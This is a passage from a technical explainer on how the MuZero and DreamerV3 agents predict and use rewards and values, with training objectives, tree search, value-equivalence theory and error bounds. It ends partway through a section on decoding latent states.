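# Inspecting the reward and value predictions of world-model agents such as MuZero and Dreamer

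## How MuZero and Dreamer make and use reward and value predictions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions maximize a numerical reward. Some agents also learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, so that they can try out sequences of actions without taking them. DeepMind's MuZero and Dreamer are two such agents. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported that MuZero matched the superhuman program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules, and that it beat earlier agents' average scores across 57 Atari video games. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran DreamerV3, the third generation of Dreamer, on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration,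 including Minecraft, where it collected diamonds without human demonstrations.

Both agents have a *reward head*, which predicts the immediate reward of a step, and a *value head*, which predicts the discounted sum of all future rewards from a given situation. The Dreamer papers call the value head the critic. The outputs of both heads can be reduced to single numbers, so a researcher can present a trained agent with a situation and read off how much reward it predicts. This makes them easier to read than most parts of a neural network. Whether the predictions are accurate and whether they show what the agent is pursuing are separate questions, but both depend on where the numbers come from and which of the agent's decisions use them.

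### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, and the agent receives an observation that often shows only part of it. In Dreamer's version of Minecraft, the observation consists of a 64 by 64 pixel image, the inventory, and readings for health, hunger and breath. The agent computes a *latent state* from its observations, which is a vector of numbers that represents a real or imagined situation.

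The agent then picks an *action* (Dreamer's version of Minecraft has 25) and receives a *reward*, a number that the task's designers chose. In Minecraft, the agent gets +1 the first time in an episode that it obtains each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, +0.01 for each heart of health it regains, and -0.01 for each heart it loses.

A *discount* γ, usually a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward τ steps away by γ^τ. DreamerV3 uses 0.997, and so does MuZero in Atari. At that rate, a reward about 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. In Minecraft, at 20 steps a second, that is under 12 seconds away.

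A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that a policy π collects from there on average:

$$v^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\right)$$

A reward prediction covers one step, so its accuracy depends only on the environment, while the accuracy of a value prediction also depends on the policy π followed from that state onward. A value of 4 can be accurate for a skilled player and far too high for a beginner in the same state.

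### MuZero's three networks

MuZero consists of three functions, each a neural network. The representation function *h* encodes the past observations into a first latent state, $s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$. In Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them, and its output is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell.

The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state, $r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k)$, where the superscript counts imagined steps. MuZero's reward head is therefore part of the dynamics function and receives the action directly. The prediction function *f* takes only a latent state and returns $p^k,v^k=f(s^k)$, where *p* is the *policy prior*, a learned guess at which actions are good, and *v* is the output of the value head.

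*Unrolling* means applying *g* repeatedly from one encoded observation, without using any new observations. The result after *k* applications is a *k*-step unrolled state. The dynamics function is deterministic, so the same action in the same latent state always leads to the same next latent state, even if the game involves chance.

MuZero has no decoder to turn a latent state back into an observation that a person can look at. Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted value equivalence, which concerns only whether the model yields correct values, so training does not require the latent state to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

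### What MuZero trains its heads on

MuZero stores the games it plays in a replay buffer. To train, it samples a position from the buffer, encodes the observations up to that point and unrolls the model for *K* = 5 steps along the actions it really took. At every step it compares three predictions with three targets:

$$\mathrm{loss}_t=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big(\ell_{\mathrm{value}}(v_t^k;\,z_{t+k})+\ell_{\mathrm{policy}}(p_t^k;\,\pi_{t+k})+\ell_{\mathrm{reward}}(r_t^k;\,u_{t+k})\Big)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

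The last term only keeps the network's weights small. The reward target *u* is the reward that the environment paid out. The policy target π is the share of visits that the tree search gave to each action. The value target *z* is a mixture:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}$$

The first *n* terms are real rewards. The last is ν, the value that MuZero's search estimated for the position *n* steps later. Using a value prediction in place of the rewards beyond some cut-off is called *bootstrapping*. In Atari, *n* is 10 and γ is 0.997, so the search value has a weight of 0.97. The value head therefore learns most of what it knows about the distant future from the same system's earlier estimates, which real rewards correct ten steps at a time.

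In board games, by contrast, MuZero skips the bootstrapping and uses the final result (−1, 0 or +1) as the value target for every position. The loss also drops the reward term, because there are no rewards before the end of the game. The reward head of a MuZero that plays Go is therefore untrained, so its output is meaningless.

In Atari, MuZero samples training positions in proportion to its prediction error, the gap between the search value ν and the target *z*, then reweights the loss to correct for the skewed sampling. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, re-runs the search on old games with newer networks. Its value targets use *n* = 5 and bootstrap from a recent copy of the value head instead of the search value, so they differ somewhat from MuZero's.

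### How the search turns predictions into a move

Before each move, MuZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many action sequences inside the world model and favours those with high predicted return. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The tree starts with only the encoded current state, and each simulation adds one node.

A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree, choosing at each node the action that maximises

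$$\bar Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average return of the earlier simulations that took this action, rescaled to between 0 and 1 using the smallest and largest averages in the tree so far. *P* is the policy prior's probability for the action, and *N* counts visits. The constants are $c_1=1.25$ and $c_2=19652$. Because $c_2$ is so large, the logarithm adds only about 0.04 even after 800 simulations, so in practice the bracket stays close to 1.25.

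Here is a made-up example of how the two terms trade off. Suppose a node has had ten visits, seven to action A and three to action B. A has an average return of 0.8 and a prior of 0.1, while B has an average return of 0.5 and a prior of 0.6. A scores 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 and B scores 0.5 + 0.59 = 1.09, so the search selects B again although its average return is lower. Further visits to B shrink its bonus, and if its returns stay low, the search goes back to A.

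When the walk reaches an action that has no node yet, the search calls *g* once for the reward and the next latent state, and *f* once for the value and the policy prior. It then sends the result back up the path. Take a simulation three steps long, with predicted rewards 0, 0 and 1, a predicted value of 4 for the last state, and a discount of 0.9 to keep the arithmetic visible. The predicted return from the root is

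$$0+0.9\cdot 0+0.9^2\cdot 1+0.9^3\cdot 4=0.81+2.916=3.726$$

The reward head supplied 0.81 of that total and the value head 2.916, or 78%. At the real discount of 0.997 the value head's share rises to about 80%. The search folds this return into the running averages of the actions along the path. (Read literally, the backup equation in the 2019 paper credits an action with the rewards after it and omits the reward of the action's own step. An implementation has to add that reward back, or an action that scores at once gets no credit for it.)

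MuZero was trained over five steps, but its search can go deeper than that and can continue past the end of a game. AlphaZero had access to the rules, so it stopped its search at finished positions and used the true result. MuZero keeps using its value head's predictions, and training encourages the head to keep predicting the same value after the game ends. The search excludes illegal moves only at the root, where it can check them with the environment.

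After the simulations, MuZero uses the visit counts to choose a move. During training it samples each action *a* with probability $N(a)^{1/T}/\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}$, where $N(a)$ is the action's visit count and *T* is the temperature. With visits of 30, 15 and 5 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. At the final temperature of 0.25, the most visited action gets 94%. The root value doesn't directly affect the choice, though an action gets visits mainly because its predicted return is high.

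Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search adds to the policy prior by varying the number of simulations in fully trained agents. In Go, playing strength kept rising with longer searches. In Atari, scores improved only slightly, levelled off at around 100 simulations, and were already good with one simulation, which amounts to following the prior. They suggest that the prior had incorporated the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the Atari model may be less accurate than the Go model. So although MuZero uses its value head at every move in every game, in Atari this affects its play less than one might expect.

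### DreamerV3's world model

Dreamer uses its predictions earlier, while it is learning how to behave. Its latent state consists of a recurrent vector $h_t$, which summarises the history, and $z_t$, a random sample from a set of categorical distributions. At each step, a sequence model computes $h_t$ from the previous $h$, $z$ and action. If there is an observation, an encoder computes the distributions for $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the observation. Otherwise, a *dynamics predictor* computes them from $h_t$ alone.

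Three heads take the pair $(h_t,z_t)$ as input. The reward head predicts the reward, the *continuation head* predicts whether the episode continues after this step, and the decoder reconstructs the observation. Dreamer's reward head, unlike MuZero's, gets no separate action input because $h_t$ already includes the previous action.

Dreamer trains its world model on replayed sequences of real experience, using a loss with three parts. The prediction loss penalises errors in the reconstruction, the reward and the continuation flag. The dynamics loss moves the dynamics predictor's distribution towards the encoder's, so that Dreamer can later predict without observations. The representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder's distribution towards the predictor's, which makes the encoder's output easier to predict. The dynamics and representation losses switch off when the two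 distributions are already close.

MuZero trains its heads on unrolled states, up to five steps deep. Dreamer trains its reward head on latent states that the encoder computed from real observations, but then uses it on latent states that the dynamics predictor generated. The reward head's reliability therefore depends on how well the dynamics loss keeps the two kinds of state alike.

The two agents also differ in which learning signals shape the latent state. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer on 14 tasks, blocking either the signal from reward and value prediction or the signal from reconstruction. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. MuZero's latent state is shaped only by the reward, value and policy signals.

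### DreamerV3's critic

Behaviour learning starts from the latent states of replayed experience. For each state, the *actor*, a separate network that holds Dreamer's policy, outputs an action, and the dynamics predictor computes the next latent state. Repeating these two steps to a horizon of 16 produces an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of latent states that the world model generates without new observations. For each state in the rollout, the reward head predicts a reward, the continuation head predicts a flag $c_t$, and the critic predicts a value.

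Dreamer combines these into a *λ-return*, working backwards from the end of the rollout:

$$R_t^{\lambda}=r_t+\gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big),\qquad R_T^{\lambda}=v_T$$

The 2025 paper prints $v_t$ where this formula has $v_{t+1}$. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, uses the next state's value, $v_{t+1}$, which is the standard form.

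The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how soon the critic's estimate takes over from the predicted rewards. Take the three-step rollout above, with no early ending, and suppose the critic assigns values of 4 and 5 to the two intermediate states. Using the critic's estimate after one step gives a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, after two steps 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, and after three steps 3.726, as before. The λ-return is 3.6 when λ is 0 and 3.726 when λ is 1. When λ is 0.5, the three returns get weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives 3.744. If the continuation head predicted only a 0.5 chance of the episode continuing past the third step, the three-step return would drop to 0.81 + 1.458 = 2.268.

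Sixteen steps of Minecraft last less than a second, while experienced players need about 20 minutes to reach a diamond. The reward head can contribute only the rewards within those steps. Dreamer's training accounts for anything later only through the critic, whose final value is weighted at about 95% in the return.

The critic learns to predict the λ-returns. Because these returns include the critic's own predictions, Hafner and colleagues also keep it close to a slowly moving average of its past parameters.

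In the 2025 version of DreamerV3, the critic learns from real rewards as well as imagined rollouts. The 2023 preprint describes training on imagined rollouts only, and the 2025 paper still says that the actor and critic learn "purely" from them, but it later adds a second critic loss. The critic fits the imagined returns with a weight of 1 and returns along replayed sequences, which use the environment's real rewards, with a weight of 0.3. The second loss is meant to improve value prediction where rewards are hard to predict. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, which documents a reimplementation, confirms that the original code includes this loss. Each replayed state gets the real reward that followed it, and the estimate then bootstraps from the first imagined λ-return at the next state.

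In the 2025 version, then, only the actor learns purely from imagined trajectories. This matters for inspection because the predictions of Dreamer's reward head and critic can be inconsistent. If the reward head misses a rare reward, the imagined returns will miss it too, but the replay loss still pushes the critic towards counting it. The 2023 recipe has no replay loss for the critic.

### DreamerV3's actor

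The actor learns from the same imagined rollouts by minimising

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\left(\frac{R_t^{\lambda}-v_t}{\max(1,S)}\right)\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)-\eta\,\mathrm{H}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)\big)$$

where sg means that no learning signal flows back through the bracket. If an imagined action led to a higher return than the critic expected from that state, the actor makes the action more likely, and if to a lower one, less likely. *S* is the spread between the 5th and the 95th percentile of returns, which keeps the scale comparable across tasks. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and η = 0.0003 rewards the actor slightly for keeping its options open. (The 2025 paper prints a plus before the entropy term. The minus here follows PyTorch's *DreamerV3ActorLoss*, and it is the sign that a bonus needs in a quantity to be minimised.)

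The critic appears twice in this formula, as the baseline $v_t$ and inside the λ-return. An error in a head therefore changes the actor during training, and the change remains even if the head is never used again.

Dreamer does not use its reward or value head to choose actions in the real environment, so deleting both from a trained agent would not change how it plays. The agent encodes the observation, updates its latent state and samples an action from the actor, "without lookahead" as Hafner and colleagues put it. PyTorch's instructions for running the agent use only the encoder, the state estimator and the actor.

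Newer agents keep much of this design. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) presents Dreamer 4, which also learns its behaviour by training in imagination and obtained Minecraft diamonds from recorded data alone. Simulus, the agent in *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025), also works without planning. Like both older agents, it treats the prediction of rewards and returns as classification.

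### Reading a head's output

Classification is an odd way to predict a number, and it affects what an inspector finds. In Atari, MuZero's reward and value heads output a probability for each of a row of bins, and each bin stands for a fixed number. DreamerV3's reward head and critic do the same. (In board games MuZero's value head is an ordinary regressor, trained on squared error.)

Training such a head requires expressing a target such as 2.3 in terms of bins. *Two-hot coding* does this by splitting a weight of 1 between the two nearest bins. If the bins are the whole numbers, 2.3 becomes a weight of 0.7 on bin 2 and 0.3 on bin 3, because 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. Training then moves the head's probabilities towards these weights. Averaging the bins, weighted by their probabilities, turns the head's output back into a single number.

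MuZero and Dreamer use bins because the scale of rewards and values varies so much. Atari scores range from single points to hundreds of thousands, and a squared error on such targets produces very large updates. With bins, the size of an update depends only on the probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues found this more stable in Atari, and Hafner and colleagues found that it improved Dreamer's average performance. One passage of the 2025 Dreamer paper describes a squared error for the reward head, but the Methods section describes the two-hot version for both the reward and value heads.

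The average can hide the shape of the predicted distribution. Suppose that from some state, an Atari agent gains 100 points half of the time and nothing the other half. A well-trained head will put half its probability near 0 and half near 100. The average is 50, the same as for a sure gain of 50 points, even though the agent never gains 50 from this state. Hafner and colleagues chose bins partly because returns can have several peaks like this. The full distribution shows the peaks, but MuZero's search and Dreamer's λ-returns receive only the average.

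That number also depends on the scale on which the bins are averaged. MuZero squashes its targets with $h(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1+0.001x)$ before binning them, uses 601 bins from −300 to 300 on the squashed scale, averages there, and then undoes the squashing. In the example, 100 becomes 9.15, the average is 4.57, and undoing the squashing gives about 30. The 2023 Dreamer does the same with a logarithm, $\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which gives about 9. The 2025 version spaces its bins exponentially, out to about 485 million on either side of zero, and averages their positions on the original scale, which gives 50. The first two results are below the true mean of 50 even if the head has learned the gamble perfectly. When predicted reward is lower than received reward in an uncertain state, part of the shortfall can therefore come from this step alone.

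A prediction of zero from Dreamer's reward head or critic may only mean that the head is untrained. Hafner and colleagues initialize the output weights of both to zero, because random weights had produced large phantom rewards that delayed learning. An untrained head therefore predicts 0 everywhere, with a flat distribution across all the bins, whereas a head that has learned that a state is worth nothing puts its probability in the bins near 0.

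### When each head is in use

MuZero uses its reward and value heads to choose moves, so changing the value head of a trained MuZero can change its next move. Dreamer uses these heads mainly during training, so the same change would have no effect unless training resumed.

| Component | While the agent acts | While the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, reward head | At every move, once per new node in the search tree; no role in board games | Fits the rewards received, over five unrolled steps |
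| MuZero, value head | At every move, once per new node | Fits ten real rewards plus a search value (Atari) or the final result (board games) |
| MuZero, policy prior | At every move, to steer the search | Fits the visit counts of the search |
| DreamerV3, reward head | Never | Fits replayed rewards; supplies the rewards in imagined rollouts |
| DreamerV3, continuation head | Never | Fits replayed episode endings; cuts imagined returns short |
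| DreamerV3, critic | Never | Fits imagined λ-returns and, at lower weight, returns on replayed rewards; supplies the actor's baseline |
| DreamerV3, actor | At every step, and alone in choosing the action | Learns from imagined λ-returns |

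## What the training objectives do and do not guarantee

A network can fit its training targets perfectly and still mislead the planner that uses it, because the targets cover only the actions the agent took. In three papers, Christopher Grimm and co-authors at DeepMind worked out what a model must get right for planning to succeed. MuZero's training loss does not require all of it. Dreamer's critic has a further problem because most of its targets come from the agent's own reward predictions.

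### Value equivalence

The theory uses the *Bellman operator*, a calculation that looks one step ahead. Take a policy π and any function *v* that assigns a number to every state. The operator adds the expected reward of the next step to the discounted number that *v* gives the state after it:

$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big]$$

Here *A* is the action that π picks in state *s*, and *S′* is the next state. Repeatedly applying the operator to any starting *v* gives the true value function of π in the limit. A learned model predicts its own rewards and next states, so it has its own operator, written with a tilde.

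Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined a model as *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal V$$

Whether a model is value equivalent to the environment depends on the chosen sets of policies and functions. Adding policies or functions can rule out more models, and including all of them leaves only the true model. Smaller sets can also be enough. For example, in an environment with 4 actions and 100 states, only the true model is left with 100 linearly independent functions and 4 policies that each always take a different action.

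A designer might still prefer a model that is value equivalent for smaller sets, because a small network can't represent everything. Grimm and colleagues trained models of equal, limited capacity either for value equivalence or to predict the next state. In Four Rooms, a small grid of connected rooms, and in the game Catch, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, most clearly when capacity was lowest.

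### Proper value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, loosened the definition by comparing the operators after *k* applications instead of one. As *k* grows, both sides turn into value functions and the starting function stops mattering. In the limit, which they named *proper value equivalence*, the definition needs only a set of policies:

$$\tilde v^{\pi}=v^{\pi}\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

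Suppose that state A leads to state B with no reward, B leads to the end with a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.9. The value of A is 0.9 and the value of B is 1. A model that predicts a jump straight from A to the end with a reward of 0.9 has the correct value for every state, although its reward and next state for A are both wrong. The error shows up if we start from *v* = 0 everywhere and apply the Bellman operator once, which gives A a value of 0.9 under the model and 0 under the environment. After two applications, the results agree for every starting *v*.

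Many models can be properly value equivalent for all policies at once. Grimm and colleagues proved that an optimal policy in any of these models is also optimal in the real environment. The same holds for models that are properly value equivalent only for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Without further information, it isn't safe to leave out any deterministic policy, because it might be the only optimal one. The model could then give it too low a value, and a planner would pass it over.

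### A model that is right about one policy

The problem can occur even in a one-step task. An agent can go left for a reward of 1 or right for a reward of 0, and then the episode ends. Its model predicts a reward of 1 for left and 2 for right. For the policy that always goes left, the true value and the model's value are both 1, so the model is properly value equivalent for that policy. But a planner that uses the model to choose between the two actions goes right, because the predicted reward is higher, and receives 0.

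| Policy | True value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 1 |
| Left 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Left half of the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 0 | 2 |

The model ranks these policies in exactly the wrong order, although it is perfect for one of them. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by such a reversal, for errors in predicted transitions.)

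Training corrects the prediction for going right only if the agent goes right. If it does so in one episode out of a hundred, the model's mean squared reward error is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, which would look like a good fit. An agent that keeps playing while it learns is partly protected, because its planner will go right, receive 0 and add that experience to the training data. An agent that learns only from recorded data, as Dreamer 4 did in Minecraft, gets no such correction, and neither does a frozen agent that a researcher is inspecting.

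### What MuZero's loss covers

The 2021 paper also connects MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence, after simplifying the loss in several ways. Grimm and colleagues replaced the classification losses with squared errors, left out the policy term and treated the search's value estimate as equal to the value head's. They averaged the loss over the states that the behaviour policy π visits in the long run, a distribution they call $d_\pi$. They also assumed that the value head's worst error at any state is less than some constant *g* times its average error over the visited states. Under these conditions,

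$$C\cdot\mathbb E_{d_\pi}\big[\ell(S_t)\big]\;\ge\;\big\lVert v^{\pi}-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^{K}v^{\pi}\big\rVert_{d_\pi}^2$$

The left side is a constant times the average simplified loss. It bounds the squared gap between the true values and the values obtained by running the model for *K* steps under π and adding the true values at the end. If the loss were zero, the model would therefore be properly value equivalent for π on the states that π visits.

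The proof breaks the gap on the right into three parts: how far the value head is from its own *n*-step target, how far the model's value predictions have drifted from the real ones after *K* steps, and the reward errors along the way. MuZero's loss penalizes all three. But with MuZero's Atari settings (γ = 0.997, *n* = 10, *K* = 5), the constant *C* exceeds 4,700 even if *g* is 1, its most favourable value. A root-mean-square loss of 0.1 would then allow a value gap of almost 7.

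More importantly, the result covers only the policy that collected the data, while the guarantee for planning requires it to hold for all deterministic policies. In the left-right example, it covers only the agent that always goes left.

The 2020 paper was more optimistic about MuZero. It conjectured that MuZero trains on enough policies and functions to approximately span what planning needs, since its action sequences come from a policy that keeps changing and its functions include all the value bins and the policy outputs. In the later paper, Grimm and colleagues tried to widen this set by storing past versions of the policy with their value functions and adding a loss that trained the model to predict those values too. This slightly improved the median score of a version of MuZero without a replay buffer, run for 500 million frames on 57 Atari games. They noted that an ordinary replay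 buffer, which holds data from older policies, may already provide part of the benefit.

A replay buffer contains data only from policies that the agent has run. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) presents experiments supporting the hypothesis that MuZero's model is not value equivalent for policies it has never executed, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy.

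### Models that are almost value equivalent

No trained network satisfies these equations exactly. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) replaces the equalities with a tolerance ε. If the model's value for every policy is within ε of the true value in every state, the policy that is optimal in the model is at most 2ε worse than the best policy in the environment. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate the best policy by ε and overestimate a worse one by ε. In the left-right example the real gap is 1, so a planner would not go right if the model's values were all off by less than 0.5.

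When the tolerance applies to *k*-step predictions that end in estimated values, the bound on the loss becomes

$$\frac{2\,(\varepsilon+2\gamma^{k}\varepsilon_{\text{approx}})}{1-\gamma^{k}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the largest error in the estimated values. For *k* = 5 and γ = 0.997 this comes to about 134ε + 264 $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$. A value head that is off by 0.1 in some state could then cost up to 26 points of return, even if the model's five-step predictions were perfect. These are worst cases, and they also require the tolerance to hold for every policy, which MuZero's training never checks.

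The 2022 paper also shows why the obvious remedy, training on more functions, can make planning worse. Grimm and colleagues trained models of different capacities in Four Rooms to match between 1 and 19 random functions. Some of the low-capacity models planned better with fewer functions because they matched those functions more accurately.

### Correct values from a wrong picture

A correct value doesn't show that the model represents the situation correctly. Grimm and colleagues followed the environment's optimal policy inside a random model of Four Rooms that was properly value equivalent for all policies. The path included many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow. The values were still correct for every policy because the errors balanced out.

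A model can provably make any prediction about features that don't affect value, such as the background of an image, without making its values any worse. So even if a MuZero value head correctly predicts the value of a chess position or an Atari screen, the latent state may still encode the wrong layout, or no layout that a person could recover.

MuZero's loss is stricter than proper value equivalence in one respect: in Atari, it includes a separate reward term, so it would penalize the A-to-end model for predicting a reward of 0.9 where the environment gave 0. This term rules out some incorrect models of the environment, but only along action sequences in the training data. Dreamer also has a loss for reconstructing observations, which encourages its latent states to resemble the environment.

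### What "value" means in each agent

MuZero's value head learns from targets that contain real rewards, while Dreamer's critic learns mostly from rewards that the reward head predicts. A Dreamer critic output of 4 roughly means that the actor would collect 4 points of *predicted* reward inside the world model.

The critic therefore inherits the reward head's errors, and the long horizon magnifies them. Suppose the reward head overrates every step by δ and episodes never end. A critic that learns only from imagination, as in the 2023 version of DreamerV3, will settle on values that are too high by

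$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount of 0.997, an error of δ per step adds up to 333δ. An error of 0.01 per step, the size of Minecraft's reward for regaining one heart, makes the critic's value 3.3 too high, which is more than the total reward for three of the items on the way to a diamond. The critic can fit its targets perfectly and still be this far off, because the targets contain the error. The 2025 version's extra loss on real rewards reduces the error, but it has less weight than the loss on imagined returns.

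Reward-head errors also affect MuZero's value head in Atari, because its search values include predicted rewards. As a rough calculation, suppose that each search value consists of five predicted rewards followed by the value head's output, and that the reward head again overestimates each step's reward by δ. Ten real rewards precede each search value in the target, so the value head's error settles at about 109δ, a third of Dreamer's. In board games this error is zero because MuZero does not use the reward head.

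If Dreamer's critic predicts higher values than the returns the agent actually gets, the error may come from the critic, the reward head or the dynamics predictor. A researcher can test the reward head separately by comparing its predictions on replayed states with the known rewards.

### How reward and dynamics errors add up

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a bound that treats reward errors and dynamics errors separately. They compared the discounted return $J$ that a policy gets in the real environment with the return $\hat J$ that it gets in a learned model with learned rewards:

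$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}+D\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma},\qquad D=\frac{\gamma m L_r}{1-\gamma m L_f},\qquad m=1+L_\pi$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest error in predicted reward for any state and action, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state. The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the dynamics, the reward and the policy can change with their inputs. The factor *D* weights dynamics errors relative to reward errors. The analysis adds up predicted rewards without a critic, but it multiplies reward errors by the same $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a critic trained in imagination does.

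The dynamics term is larger because a wrong state leads to a slightly different action, which leads to a state that is further off. With γ = 0.9, $L_r$ = 1 and $L_f$ = $L_\pi$ = 0.5, the coefficients are 10 for reward errors and about 42 for dynamics errors.

The bound requires $\gamma m L_f<1$. At Dreamer's discount, this condition holds only if nearby states hardly drift apart over time. Many games violate it, since a difference of one pixel can decide whether a ball hits the paddle. Timor and colleagues do not resolve that case. They also assume deterministic dynamics, whereas Dreamer samples its latent states.

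The bound held in all 525 small problems used to test it, some synthetic and some from classical linear control, but it was typically loose. The median bound was 286 times the real gap on the synthetic problems and 29 times on the control problems, although it was nearly exact in a few cases. The bound is more useful for understanding which errors matter than for predicting how far off a particular agent's returns will be.

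### Splitting data between rewards and dynamics

The same paper asks how to spend a fixed budget on two kinds of data: transitions, which train the dynamics model, and reward labels, which train the reward model. It assumes that each error falls as a power of the number of samples, $N^{-\alpha}$ for dynamics and $N^{-\beta}$ for reward. The split that minimizes the bound is then

$$\frac{N_{\text{dyn}}}{N_{\text{rew}}}=D\cdot\frac{\alpha\,c_{\text{rew}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{\beta\,c_{\text{dyn}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}$$

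where *D* is the factor from the bound, the *c* terms are the costs per sample and the errors are those at the optimum. Cheaper reward labels shift the budget towards rewards. So does a shorter horizon, because dynamics errors then have less time to grow.

To estimate the exponents, Timor and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an artificial environment with 12-dimensional states. The fitted exponents were 0.11 for dynamics and 0.96 for reward, so ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89% and the dynamics error by 22%. Reward is easier to predict because it is one number, while the next state is twelve. With these exponents, equal costs and the constants from the example above, a dynamics error ten times the reward error would call for almost five transitions per reward label.

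The formula had a median discrepancy of about 5% on 18 nonlinear test problems when it used the measured sensitivity of the policy's value to each kind of error. When it used the worst-case constants from the bound instead, it overestimated the ratio by a factor of about 2,000 on 30 control problems. MuZero and Dreamer usually get a reward with every transition, so they have no split to choose. The result matters more when rewards are expensive, for example when people have to label them.

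### Noisy rewards and biased rewards

Some reward errors harm the policy more than others. Timor and colleagues analysed REINFORCE, a method that makes each action more or less likely depending on the return that followed it. They found that reward noise leaves the average policy update unchanged if it averages zero and is independent from step to step and of what the agent did. The noise does make single updates more erratic, but averaging over N rollouts divides the extra variance by N. Dreamer's actor learns in a similar way to REINFORCE, with the critic's estimate subtracted from the return.

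In the left-right example, suppose we flip a fair coin for each reward, adding 1 on heads and subtracting 1 on tails. Going left still earns 1 more on average, and enough rollouts will reveal this. So it can make sense to buy many cheap, noisy reward labels instead of a few accurate ones, depending on how fast the noise falls as the price rises.

Systematic error is different. If the learned reward is off by a fixed amount *b(s, a)* in each state and action, the average update becomes

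$$\mathbb E[\tilde g]=g+\nabla_\theta B(\theta)$$

where *g* is the correct update and *B* is the discounted sum of the errors that the policy can expect to meet. More rollouts do not remove the second term. If the model always adds 2 to the reward for going right, averaging only makes the agent more certain that right is better.

A trained reward head's errors are mostly of this systematic kind. Noise in the rewards it learned from may average out, but the trained head always gives the same output for the same latent state, so an error recurs in every rollout that passes through that state. The result about harmless noise therefore applies to noisy reward labels, but we can infer little from it about the errors that remain in the head after training.

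Systematic errors affect the policy only if *B* differs between policies. If the reward head adds 0.01 to every step and all episodes have the same length, *B* is the same for every policy and the update is still correct, even though the critic's values may be 3.3 too high. If the agent can end an episode early, the same error rewards it for prolonging the episode. In the left-right example, an error of 2 on a single action is enough to reverse the agent's choice. The damage from a value error depends on how the error differs between the options the agent is comparing, so the size of the error alone is a poor guide.

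## What decoded and visualized imagination shows

Researchers have to examine a trained agent's latent states to find out how far its imagined futures drift from the real ones, because they can't determine this from bounds or made-up examples. These states are unlabeled vectors, each with 9,216 numbers in an Atari MuZero. Researchers have made such vectors readable by projecting, decoding or probing them, and have learned much more about the scene this way than about reward or value.

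### Projections, decoders and probes

A *projection* turns each latent state into a point in a two- or three-dimensional plot. The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps only the coordinates along the directions in which the states vary most. The plot shows which situations the network places close together, and whether an imagined path stays among the states that real observations produce. It can't show what a location means, and two points that overlap may be far apart in a direction that PCA dropped.

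Dreamer already has a decoder, but MuZero needs an extra one. If a researcher trains it together with the agent, its loss also shapes the latent states. Training it afterwards on a frozen agent leaves them unchanged. An accurate image shows that the latent state contains the information pictured, unless the decoder is filling in what usually appears there, while an inaccurate image is harder to interpret.

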